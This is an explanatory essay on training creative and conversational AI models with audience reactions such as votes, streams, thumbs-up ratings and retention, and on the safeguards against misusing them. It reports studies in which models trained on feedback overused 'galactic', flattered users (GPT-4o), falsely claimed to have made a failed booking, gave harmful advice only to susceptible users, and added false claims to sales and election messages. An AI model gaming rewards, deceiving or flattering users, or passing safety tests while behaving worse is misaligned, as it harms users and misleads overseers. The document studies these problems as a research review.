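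The bestselling AI books also borrowed more of their language. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each book made up of phrases that appear in at most five other books and nowhere in a very large sample of internet text. The average was 41.6% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2% for self-published bestsellers with none, and 19.1% for novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Among the AI bestsellers, those with more of these phrases earned more. More original phrasing didn't go with higher sales among these books, although a thriller with unoriginal wording may have an excellent plot.

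### Mass production and luck

Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated a book's text, images or translation, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to tell it when AI only assisted them. Amazon doesn't share this information with customers. None of the 14,419 books in Chakrabarty's sample had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

Amazon also limits how many books an author can upload. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2023 report that put the limit at three a day, while the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy puts it at ten a week, which still allows 520 a year. Bill Johns has 445 books on Amazon that ChatGPT wrote, some of which have never sold a copy. Coral Hart published 200 AI-written romances in a year under 21 names and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per book.

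Publishing hundreds of books a year makes a hit weaker evidence of ability. Suppose every book has a 1% chance of becoming a hit through luck alone. A novelist who publishes one book a year has a 1% chance of a lucky hit that year, while someone who publishes 445 has about a 99% chance of at least one. Anyone who looked only at the bestseller list would see the hits and miss the rest. A fair assessment of an author or a model has to count all their published work, including books under other names.

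### Michael Smith's bots

Mass production also helps people fake an audience. From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a streaming fraud that used thousands of fake accounts and software to play songs automatically. Early on, he realised that too many plays of one song would alert the streaming services. In a 2018 email quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, he wrote, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". From about 2018, the head of an AI music company helped him create hundreds of thousands of songs, at one point supplying thousands a week, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

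In April 2023, subscribers to YouTube Music's family plans streamed Taylor Swift's songs a total of 9.3 million times. Smith's accounts on the same plans streamed his songs about 81 million times. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be about 400 streams each, which is unremarkable for a minor artist. Royalties come from a shared pool, so the fake plays took money from other musicians.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also give up almost $8.1 million. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted a sentence of nearly four years.

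Smith's songs would be especially misleading as training data. If a developer labelled the more-streamed song in each pair as better, a Smith song with 400 fake plays would rank above a song that 100 people had chosen to hear. These errors would be systematic, so a reward model could learn to favour the sound of whatever generator the fraudsters used.

Removing AI songs from the data wouldn't solve the problem of fake streams. If AI tracks receive 3% of Deezer's streams and 85% of those are fake, fake streams of AI tracks make up about 2.6% of all streams, while fraud of every kind makes up 8%. About two-thirds of the fake streams Deezer detected would then have gone to other music. The 2.6% and 8% figures exclude any fraud Deezer missed.

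## Likes, upvotes and retention as training rewards

Smith's bots made worthless streams look real, but even genuine reactions have many causes besides quality. Developers who want to train a model on genuine reactions have to decide which events to record, which works to compare and how to use the scores.

### From a reaction to a reward

A developer first logs an event, such as an upvote, and the conditions in which it happened. If story A has 300 upvotes and story B has 100, but A answered a prompt that thousands of people saw and B answered one that few saw, the vote counts are weak evidence of which story is better. The developer therefore pairs works that similar people saw in similar conditions, ideally two responses to the same prompt, and marks the one with more votes as preferred.

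The usual way to turn these pairs into scores is the reward-model formula σ(r_A − r_B), known as the Bradley-Terry model after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Written out, the probability that readers prefer A to B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model scores story A at 1.2 and story B at 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% probability that readers prefer A. In training, each pair adds a loss of −ln(p), where *p* is the predicted probability for the story readers preferred. If they preferred A, the loss is 0.37. If they preferred B, it is 1.17, and training corrects the two scores about twice as strongly.

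Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The model can therefore rank two terrible stories without its scores showing that both are terrible. The formula also doesn't account for the margin of votes, so a story that wins by 14 votes to 10 counts as much as one that wins by 5,000 to 10.

The developer can then use the scores for reinforcement learning or to choose among a model's finished outputs. With the second method, the developer can only pick something the model would have written anyway.

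### LitBench and Reddit's votes

Fein and colleagues used this method to build LitBench, a test of how well programs predict readers' preferences. The stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to each other's prompts. A story's votes there may depend on when it appeared, how long it is and who wrote it, so the researchers filtered the data in several steps.

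They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes or 50 words, as well as very long ones. They kept a pair only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the story with more votes appeared later. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so extra time can't explain the later story's lead in votes. They also grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until the preferred story was the shorter one as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and a separate test set of 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards.

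The filters probably left some biases in place. None of them accounts for who wrote the story, and a writer with many followers can overtake an earlier story more easily than a newcomer can, so requiring the later story to win may even have increased the share of well-known writers among the winners. The comparisons are also quite noisy, because a pair with 14 and 10 votes qualifies. If people voted independently, two equally appealing stories that each got 12 votes on average would finish at least four votes apart almost half the time.

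Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained on these pairs with language models that judged the stories without such training.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit's votes |
|---|---|
| Trained Bradley-Terry model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Trained model that answers "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Trained model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
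| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), untrained | 58% |

A small model beat much larger ones after training on the forum's votes. The untrained judges date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Reasoning sometimes hurts accuracy, but it can also help. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on subjective writing preferences and found that reward models that reasoned were more accurate than those that only produced a score.

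The filters apparently helped, but that doesn't show that the filtered votes are closer to quality, because the test set had been through the same filters as the LitBench training pairs. A smaller reward model reached only 65% when the researchers trained it on 395,000 pairs that they hadn't matched by posting time. With about a million pairs matched by time but not by length, it reached 70% and usually chose the longer story. Relying on length was bound to hurt its score, since length is no help on the filtered test.

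Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves. The winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry or confusing. These are reasonable things to like in stories that average 550 words, but a model that learned to reward punchlines might judge novels poorly. The researchers add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

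### Asking people about new stories

Fein and colleagues tested whether their reward model's agreement with Reddit's votes carried over to judging stories written by a model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 people from the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the reward model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

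This is some evidence that votes on human stories can help to choose among a model's stories. But these pairs should have been easy, because they came from opposite ends of a ranking of 64. Most pairs that a developer needs to judge are closer together, so the reward model would presumably agree with people less often. On the other hand, individual readers disagree so much that even a perfect model of average taste would fall well short of 100%. The researchers didn't report how often the reward model agreed with the majority preference in each pair, which might be more or less than 57%.

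### Votes in newer story models

Later researchers have used LitBench as a standard test. *UniCreative* (2026) calls LitBench's labels expert-annotated, although they come from the votes of ordinary Reddit users. A developer who believed this would take a high score to mean agreement with literary experts. *EnGRICH* (2026) adds LitBench's training pairs to its own training data and shows its model each test pair in both orders, so that a bias toward the first story doesn't affect the result.

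Xia and colleagues labelled about 6,000 of their roughly 100,000 pairs by readership. These pairs came from the Chinese website Douban and matched stories from the same genre or the same author's column. Comparing stories by one author is a useful precaution because it keeps the author's fame roughly constant. But in their introduction they say they preferred the story with more upvotes, while in their description of the method they say they used the number of readers. Readers include people who opened a story and hated it, so the two measures could favour different stories.

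More than half of the 100,000 pairs use a language model's judgment instead, and most of the rest compare either a human story with a machine rewrite of it or two machine versions, one of them guided by a human story. The resulting reward model picked the best of four stories 75% of the time in the researchers' benchmark, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. This doesn't show that audience data are a good source of labels, because they made up too little of the training set.

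*Right in the Right Way* used votes more cautiously. It trained the writing model to imitate 25,000 high-scoring Reddit stories, but its reinforcement learning relied on a Gemini model that compared stories for coherence, imagery, tension and other qualities. The writing model therefore got no reward for finding new ways to attract votes.

### Reactions inside AI products

A company that runs a writing or music generator can record many user actions besides votes, but each can happen for reasons unrelated to quality.

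| Event | What a developer might infer | What else could explain it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The reply was good | It flattered the user | Asking again a week later |
| Reroll (asking for another version) | The user disliked the output | Curiosity | Which version the user keeps |
| Download | The user admired the work | A deadline, or a wish for a backup | Whether the user plays or reads it again |
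| Edit | The work was worth improving, or full of faults | A client's instructions | How much of the original survives |
| Long conversation | The user enjoyed it | The model kept misunderstanding | Whether the user got what they wanted |
| Return visit | The user valued the last visit | Habit, or an unfinished story | Whether the user is glad they came back |

Downloads and edits mostly measure use. Someone making a training video may download a bland background track because it doesn't distract from the speaker, and never listen to it for pleasure. An editor may rewrite half of a promising story but leave a dull product description alone. A developer who treated either event as a sign of approval would draw the wrong conclusion.

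According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the story-sharing website Wattpad and Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, collect detailed data on how readers engage with stories. Platforms can use such data to pay writers or recommend books, so the fact that they collect it doesn't show that they train models on it.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* also describes a reader of fanfiction who was so impatient for the next chapter that they put each new one into ChatGPT and read its continuation while they waited. The reader was devoted to the human author's story, and might have thought the continuations were merely better than nothing. ChatGPT's logs would still show a devoted user who returned for every instalment.

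### The Chai experiments

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) directly compares several of these signals and describes attempts to make the conversations longer and bring more users back.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to send. They trained the reward model without paying anyone to label replies. In one version, they marked a reply as engaging if the user continued the conversation. In another, they marked it as good if the user didn't ask for a different reply, and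 a third version required both.

They randomly assigned new users to one of these reward models or to the same chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

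The changes are relative to the chatbot without a reward model, and the retention changes have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. Predicting continuation lengthened conversations by far the most but improved retention the least, by about half as much as avoiding rerolls did.

The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a long session can include time the user would rather have spent elsewhere. It also suggests that Chai's users mostly rerolled replies because they disliked them. That might not be true of an image generator, where people often ask for several versions before choosing one.

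Under the continuation label, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, even if the user stopped only because it was bedtime. Across millions of conversations this is largely noise, but it becomes bias if certain kinds of reply tend to come last. A chatbot that learns to avoid the replies that come before a goodbye might stop bringing stories to a satisfying end.

Irvine and colleagues also asked users to rate 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. They were apparently more useful for identifying bad replies. Training the reward model to avoid one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, but training it to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length.

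Reply speed also affects conversation length. When the researchers delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with two seconds they became 6% shorter. If a company compares a fast model with a slower one that writes better, users may talk less to the slower one just because they get tired of waiting.

The study did not ask users whether their conversations had been worthwhile, which is a bigger limitation than its age or its draft state (some of the results are still marked "X%"). Someone may come back every day for a month because a chatbot tells good stories, or because they are lonely and in the habit of talking to it. Retention is probably a better signal than conversation length, but it can't distinguish between these cases.

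### Thumbs-up and flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI, a much larger company, had trouble with an explicit rating in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

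OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to relying too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a later account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In another passage from that account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it wrote that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check.

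Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins on the primary reward alone, but if the two rewards are weighted equally, it gets 0.6 and the flattering reply gets 0.75. The flattering reply wins whenever the thumbs-up reward has more than about 36% of the weight, even though it still scores lower on the primary reward.

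The ratings plausibly caused the flattery, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in combination. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* makes a stronger claim, that the company attributed the flattery to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the update that differed only in whether they used them.

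OpenAI's checks before the launch also relied on users' immediate approval. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead because of these results. If flattery raises ratings in training, it will probably also raise them in a test that measures the same kind of reaction from the same users, so the test can't detect the problem.

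OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is consistent with Chai's experience of star ratings. A developer could therefore use low ratings to find faults while giving much less weight to high ones.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do. It said the company also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a less immediate signal than a thumbs-up, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. The post describes how OpenAI measures success, which may differ from what it uses to train its models.

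### What accuracy on past votes can show

A reward model that agrees with 78% of unseen votes has learned something about the people who voted, but how much it has learned about the stories depends on why it disagrees with the other 22%. Noise in the votes can make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose luck reverses 15% of the labels, and the model identifies the story that voters really prefer 90% of the time. It will then match 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the labels.

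Bias in the votes can inflate a model's test score. If famous authors get extra votes in both the training and the test data, a model that learns to recognise their style will score higher on the test without learning anything about which stories are better.

Accuracy on past votes also can't show what will happen when a model writes stories to raise the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using LitBench's reward model to train a recent language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The training ran for 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 stories for each prompt. At intervals, another language model graded its stories on 22 criteria, and the researchers combined the grades into a score from 0 to 100.

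The reward rose throughout training, but the independent grade peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. A space opera that uses the word may deserve its upvotes, and the original votes couldn't show that overusing it was a problem, because human authors hadn't put it in every story. The reward model scores one story at a time, so it can't penalise repetition across stories.

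The share of the writing model's private reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the votes, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. This suggests that the writing model had come to treat the task as writing for that forum, but a phrase in a reasoning trace is weak evidence of why a model writes the way it does.

Baldo and colleagues then repeated the training, using a second language model to find bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Whenever it found one, later stories with that habit lost points. The habits it found included overblown cosmic powers, sentimental epilogues, twists that revealed hidden heroism, and excessive length. Length was a problem even though Fein and colleagues had balanced the lengths of the stories in each pair. Balancing removes the overall advantage of longer stories in the data, but it doesn't guarantee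 that a reward model will mark a story down for going on too long.

With these penalties, the final grade was 60.5 instead of 54.8, while the reward was lower. The improvement is hard to interpret because the same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and graded the stories, so the writing model may have partly learned to write what GLM grades highly. This doesn't explain the decline in the original run, where GLM proposed no penalties. No human readers compared the stories, though, and people might have judged them best at a different point in training than GLM did.

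The researchers also tried to repair a counselling chatbot's reward model, which had learned from psychologists' preferences instead of audience votes. They added about 15,000 pairs with examples of the bad habits to its training data, but its accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. When they trained the chatbot against the repaired model, the chatbot's reward again rose while an independent measure of its counselling eventually fell, and most of its bad habits were new.

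## Manipulation by models rewarded for audience reaction, and safeguards

Baldo and colleagues' model put the word "galactic" in every story, which is tiresome but harmless. But a model that sells things, gives advice or chats with its readers may be able to raise its score by deceiving them, and researchers have produced this behaviour in simulations. Developers can reduce the risk by collecting better reactions or by optimising less against them, though it helps to know first how much of a high score comes from quality.

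### Quality and hooks in a winning score

Suppose an audience score is the sum of a work's quality and its hook strength, meaning how well it grabs attention regardless of merit. The two are independent and follow bell curves, with a variance of 1 for quality and 3 for hook strength, so the score has a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring of 1,000 randomly drawn works is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 6.5 points. Quality accounts for a quarter of the score's variance, so it contributes about 1.6 of those points on average, and hook strength contributes the other 4.9.

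Choosing by score still helps here, because the winner has about a 97% chance of being better than the average work. But choosing by quality itself would have gained 3.2 points, and a writing model trained on such winners would mostly learn from their hooks.

This assumes that a strong hook never makes a work worse. Suppose instead that a story can be too lurid as well as too dull, and that its quality falls by a tenth of the square of its hook strength. Readers notice this only afterwards, so the audience score stays the same.

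| Works compared | Rise in score | Rise in quality if hooks are harmless | Rise in hook strength | Change in quality if extreme hooks do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | +0.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

Picking the highest-scoring of ten works helps, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 does harm. This would be hard to see in data on existing works, because the score's correlation with quality across all works is only slightly lower when extreme hooks do harm (0.46) than when they don't (0.50).

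Training can also make a rare kind of output common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model with three possible outputs. The model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature gives the third the highest reward. Training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/λ), where *r* is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. After training, the model produces the third output more often than the first if the third's reward is higher by more than about 3.2λ.

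### Rare, enormous errors

If one of the 1,000 works contains a gimmick worth 20 extra points, that work wins almost regardless of its quality. The winner is then on average no better than a work picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They write the measured reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, then as the threshold *t* rises,

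E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

Works above a very high threshold are therefore only as good as the average work. If the error has thin tails instead, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the selected works keeps rising with the threshold.

Developers usually discourage extreme behaviour by penalising a model for moving away from its original version. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions assign to each text. But the penalty for a rare exploit may be very small. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a text with a reward of 10,000. If training raises that chance to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence rises by only about 0.02, because the model writes as before the other 999 times.

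Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests the errors were thin-tailed too. Raw sales or view counts would be riskier rewards, because a few hits have enormous totals. A developer can cap the reward or base it only on which of two works did better.

That wouldn't remove the trade-off between hooks and quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true performance eventually fell as optimisation continued, both when researchers picked the best of many outputs and when they used reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on quality. They give an example in which only works of middling quality have errors, so the highest scores go to middling works with large errors. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that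 train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way, sometimes before one full pass through the training data.

### Targeting susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The Llama model had already had safety training and at the start behaved well in almost all the simulated situations.

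In one of these, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say it had made the booking. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

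Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. Even when only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. This behaviour earns the highest total reward because the other 98% prefer good advice. It also makes the harm hard to find. Models trained this way scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

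Two safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

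The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can find people who reward harmful advice, if they exist. It can't show how many real people would, because the researchers decided which simulated users would do so. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that real users' ratings can reward at least flattery. An app that writes interactive stories could treat gullible readers differently, whereas a printed novel has the same text for everyone.

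### Selling, campaigning and posting

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. The models wrote two versions from the same facts, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. The models learned to imitate the majority's choice in the simpler training method, and in the second method they also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives results for the second method.

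| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
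| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

For example, one trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product information didn't mention the material. Deception increased in five of the six rows even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and in the sales task Qwen became more deceptive but won hardly any more often.

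El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the one that raised it by 14% gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

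El and Zou also checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgments, but on only 20 messages for each kind of harm. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, as high as some of the rates in the table. False alarms are a less likely explanation for the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, unless training made honest posts look more suspicious.

### Simulated audiences and real ones

In both experiments, language models stood in for the audience. Real customers may check a claim or return a product that doesn't match its description, and El and Zou acknowledge that this could discourage fabrication. They also tested their sales model on people, who preferred its description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The sales gains therefore carried over to people, but the test didn't show whether people would have objected to the false claims.

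Simulated readers can also have different tastes from real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compares models' choices with real clicks in Upworthy's headline tests. A small Qwen model, asked which of two headlines it would click, picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, close to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, scored 72.1%. After training on click data, the small model scored 86.5%. The two headlines in each pair had clearly different click rates, and pairs with closer rates would probably have lowered every score.

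The untrained Qwen model tended to choose headlines with question marks, although real readers clicked on them less. A writer trained to write headlines the model would choose could therefore learn to use questions, even though they attract fewer clicks. The trained version predicted clicks much better, but a writer that learned from it would be optimising for clicks, whether or not readers were glad they had clicked.

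### Changing what the audience likes

A system can make people like what it already offers instead of learning what they like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes this possibility for a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Suppose a reader chooses thrillers 60% of the time and the system always predicts a thriller. If it shows her so many thrillers that she starts choosing them 90% of the time, its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, although it has learned nothing more about her taste.

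Such an incentive is "hidden" as long as the system doesn't act on it, but a change in the training method could make the system start to do so. For example, a system rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by changing what people will like next year, but one rewarded for a year of clicks might. Williams and colleagues tried rewards covering up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. Their training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

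*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for changing people's preferences. The table shows how well the recommendations matched three sets of user tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
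| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and badly when judged by the other two sets of tastes. The penalty reduced its success on the usual measure by about 30%. Penalizing changes in taste can also discourage good changes, such as a reader gradually learning to enjoy difficult poetry. The results don't determine which tastes deserve priority.

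A popular writing model could affect later training data in the same way. If its style became so common that readers grew used to it, they might vote for stories in that style, and a new reward model trained on those votes would give that style even higher scores.

### Collecting better reactions

Most safeguards change how a developer collects or uses reactions, and they deal with different errors.

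| Safeguard | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Showing works to random people | Bias from promotion and fame, noise from lucky placement | Hooks in the work itself |
| Hiding vote counts until people vote | Noise from early luck | The voters' own biases |
| Measuring approval among people who tried the work | Bias from titles and prominence | Differences in who tries it |
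| Delayed ratings and regret questions | Bias towards impulse and early deception | Lasting false beliefs, people who don't answer |
| Approval across different groups | Bias peculiar to one group | Hooks that work on everyone |
| Blind expert audits | Bias that experts don't share | The experts' own tastes |
| Limits on optimisation | Neither, but less exploitation of bias | The errors in the score |
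| Evaluating without training | Neither, but no direct training on the errors | The errors in the score |

Showing works to random people prevents an editor's choice or a large following from deciding who sees them, but it can take many views when reactions are rare. To distinguish click rates of 1.0% and 1.2% reliably, a site has to show each headline about 43,000 times. Advertisers can get this many views more easily than fiction sites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained on about seven million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text. Each ad had at least 2,000 views. At a click rate of 1%, 2,000 views produce about 20 clicks, with a typical error of four or five either way, so individual pairs would be noisy, but a reward model can average out much of the noise across millions of pairs. The model still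 learns which ads get clicks, including any that get them by misleading people.

Hiding vote counts is easy, and success in the Music Lab experiment was more predictable without visible counts. If a site hides the counts but still puts popular stories at the top, early luck still determines which ones people read. If it also randomises the order, good stories are harder to find.

Dividing approvals by the number of people who tried a work keeps a clever title from raising the score just by attracting more readers. But a model rewarded for this rate could learn to choose titles that put off everyone except likely fans. A developer can prevent this by randomly assigning readers to stories before they see the titles, although that means asking some people to read stories they wouldn't have chosen.

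Delayed ratings work best when people discover the problem later. A traveller who gave the booking chatbot a thumbs-up would presumably change her rating after reaching the airport. Asking readers a week later whether they regret finishing a story could help distinguish satisfying suspense from gimmicky cliffhangers. But if each of 200 reinforcement learning steps had to wait a week for ratings, training would take almost four years. A developer would therefore need a reward model to predict the delayed ratings, and the writing model could exploit the reward model's errors. Delayed ratings also can't reveal a false belief that a user never corrects.

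Approval from several groups is a better guide to quality when different things hook different people. Suppose four groups each respond to quality and to their own independent hook, with the same variances as before. Choosing the work with the highest average score out of 1,000 raises the quality gain from 1.6 to about 2.5. If all four groups respond to the same hook, the gain stays at 1.6.

El and Zou's results suggest that some hooks work across audiences and others only on particular ones. They repeated their experiments with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of by biographies. Populism and misrepresentation increased on average with both audiences, but election disinformation increased only with the audience described by biographies. Requiring approval from both might therefore have discouraged disinformation more than populism. Requiring broad approval also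 penalises good work for a small audience, such as death metal or experimental poetry.

### Blind readings by people

Using a language model to judge stories is cheaper than hiring readers, but it can replace one bias with another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from models that reason before writing with stories from models that don't. A panel of language models preferred the reasoning models' stories in 89% of comparisons on five aspects of psychological depth. Seven human readers preferred them 58% of the time on these aspects and 55% overall. The panel's preference was partly associated with surface features such as shorter sentences. Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models often favoured machine-written stories over human ones.

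*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that small trained models used as judges couldn't reliably tell stories from scrambled text when asked which was "more creative". One favoured the scrambled text, apparently because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The others mostly chose based on the position of each text.

Human audits of creative text are usually small. The main blind study in *SceneWeave* (2026), which adapts prose into drama, used four theatre students and eight works. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports that readers preferred scripts written with learned skills in 49 of 75 comparisons, or 65%. Two of the five readers had co-written the paper, and 75 comparisons made by five people are less informative than 75 independent ones. A developer needs nearly 800 independent comparisons to reliably detect a real preference of 55%.

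The sample also has to suit the suspected problem. An auditor may like the galactic empire in one story, and would have to read many stories to notice that they all have one. If a chatbot misleads only 2% of users, an auditor has to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of finding one in which the user was misled. Sampling only conversations with vulnerable users would take fewer, provided the developer can identify those users.

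### Optimising less

Whether optimising less helps depends on the type of error. In the example with harmless hooks, choosing the best work out of 10 instead of 1,000 halves the gain in quality, and three quarters of the gain in score still comes from hooks, so the limit only reduces quality. When extreme hooks do harm, choosing the best of 10 is much better.

The developer therefore needs evidence other than the reward to decide where to stop. In Baldo and colleagues' original run, only the separate grader showed when the stories started getting worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly uses held-out data to decide how many outputs to compare before choosing the best.

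Penalties for particular bad habits, like those Baldo and colleagues added, may allow more training before quality falls. The method needs a large model to identify new habits every five steps and a smaller one to check every story. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a related approach for headlines. It treats clickbait as an exaggerated form of legitimate attention-seeking, so it uses one model to encourage engaging features and another to limit exaggeration.

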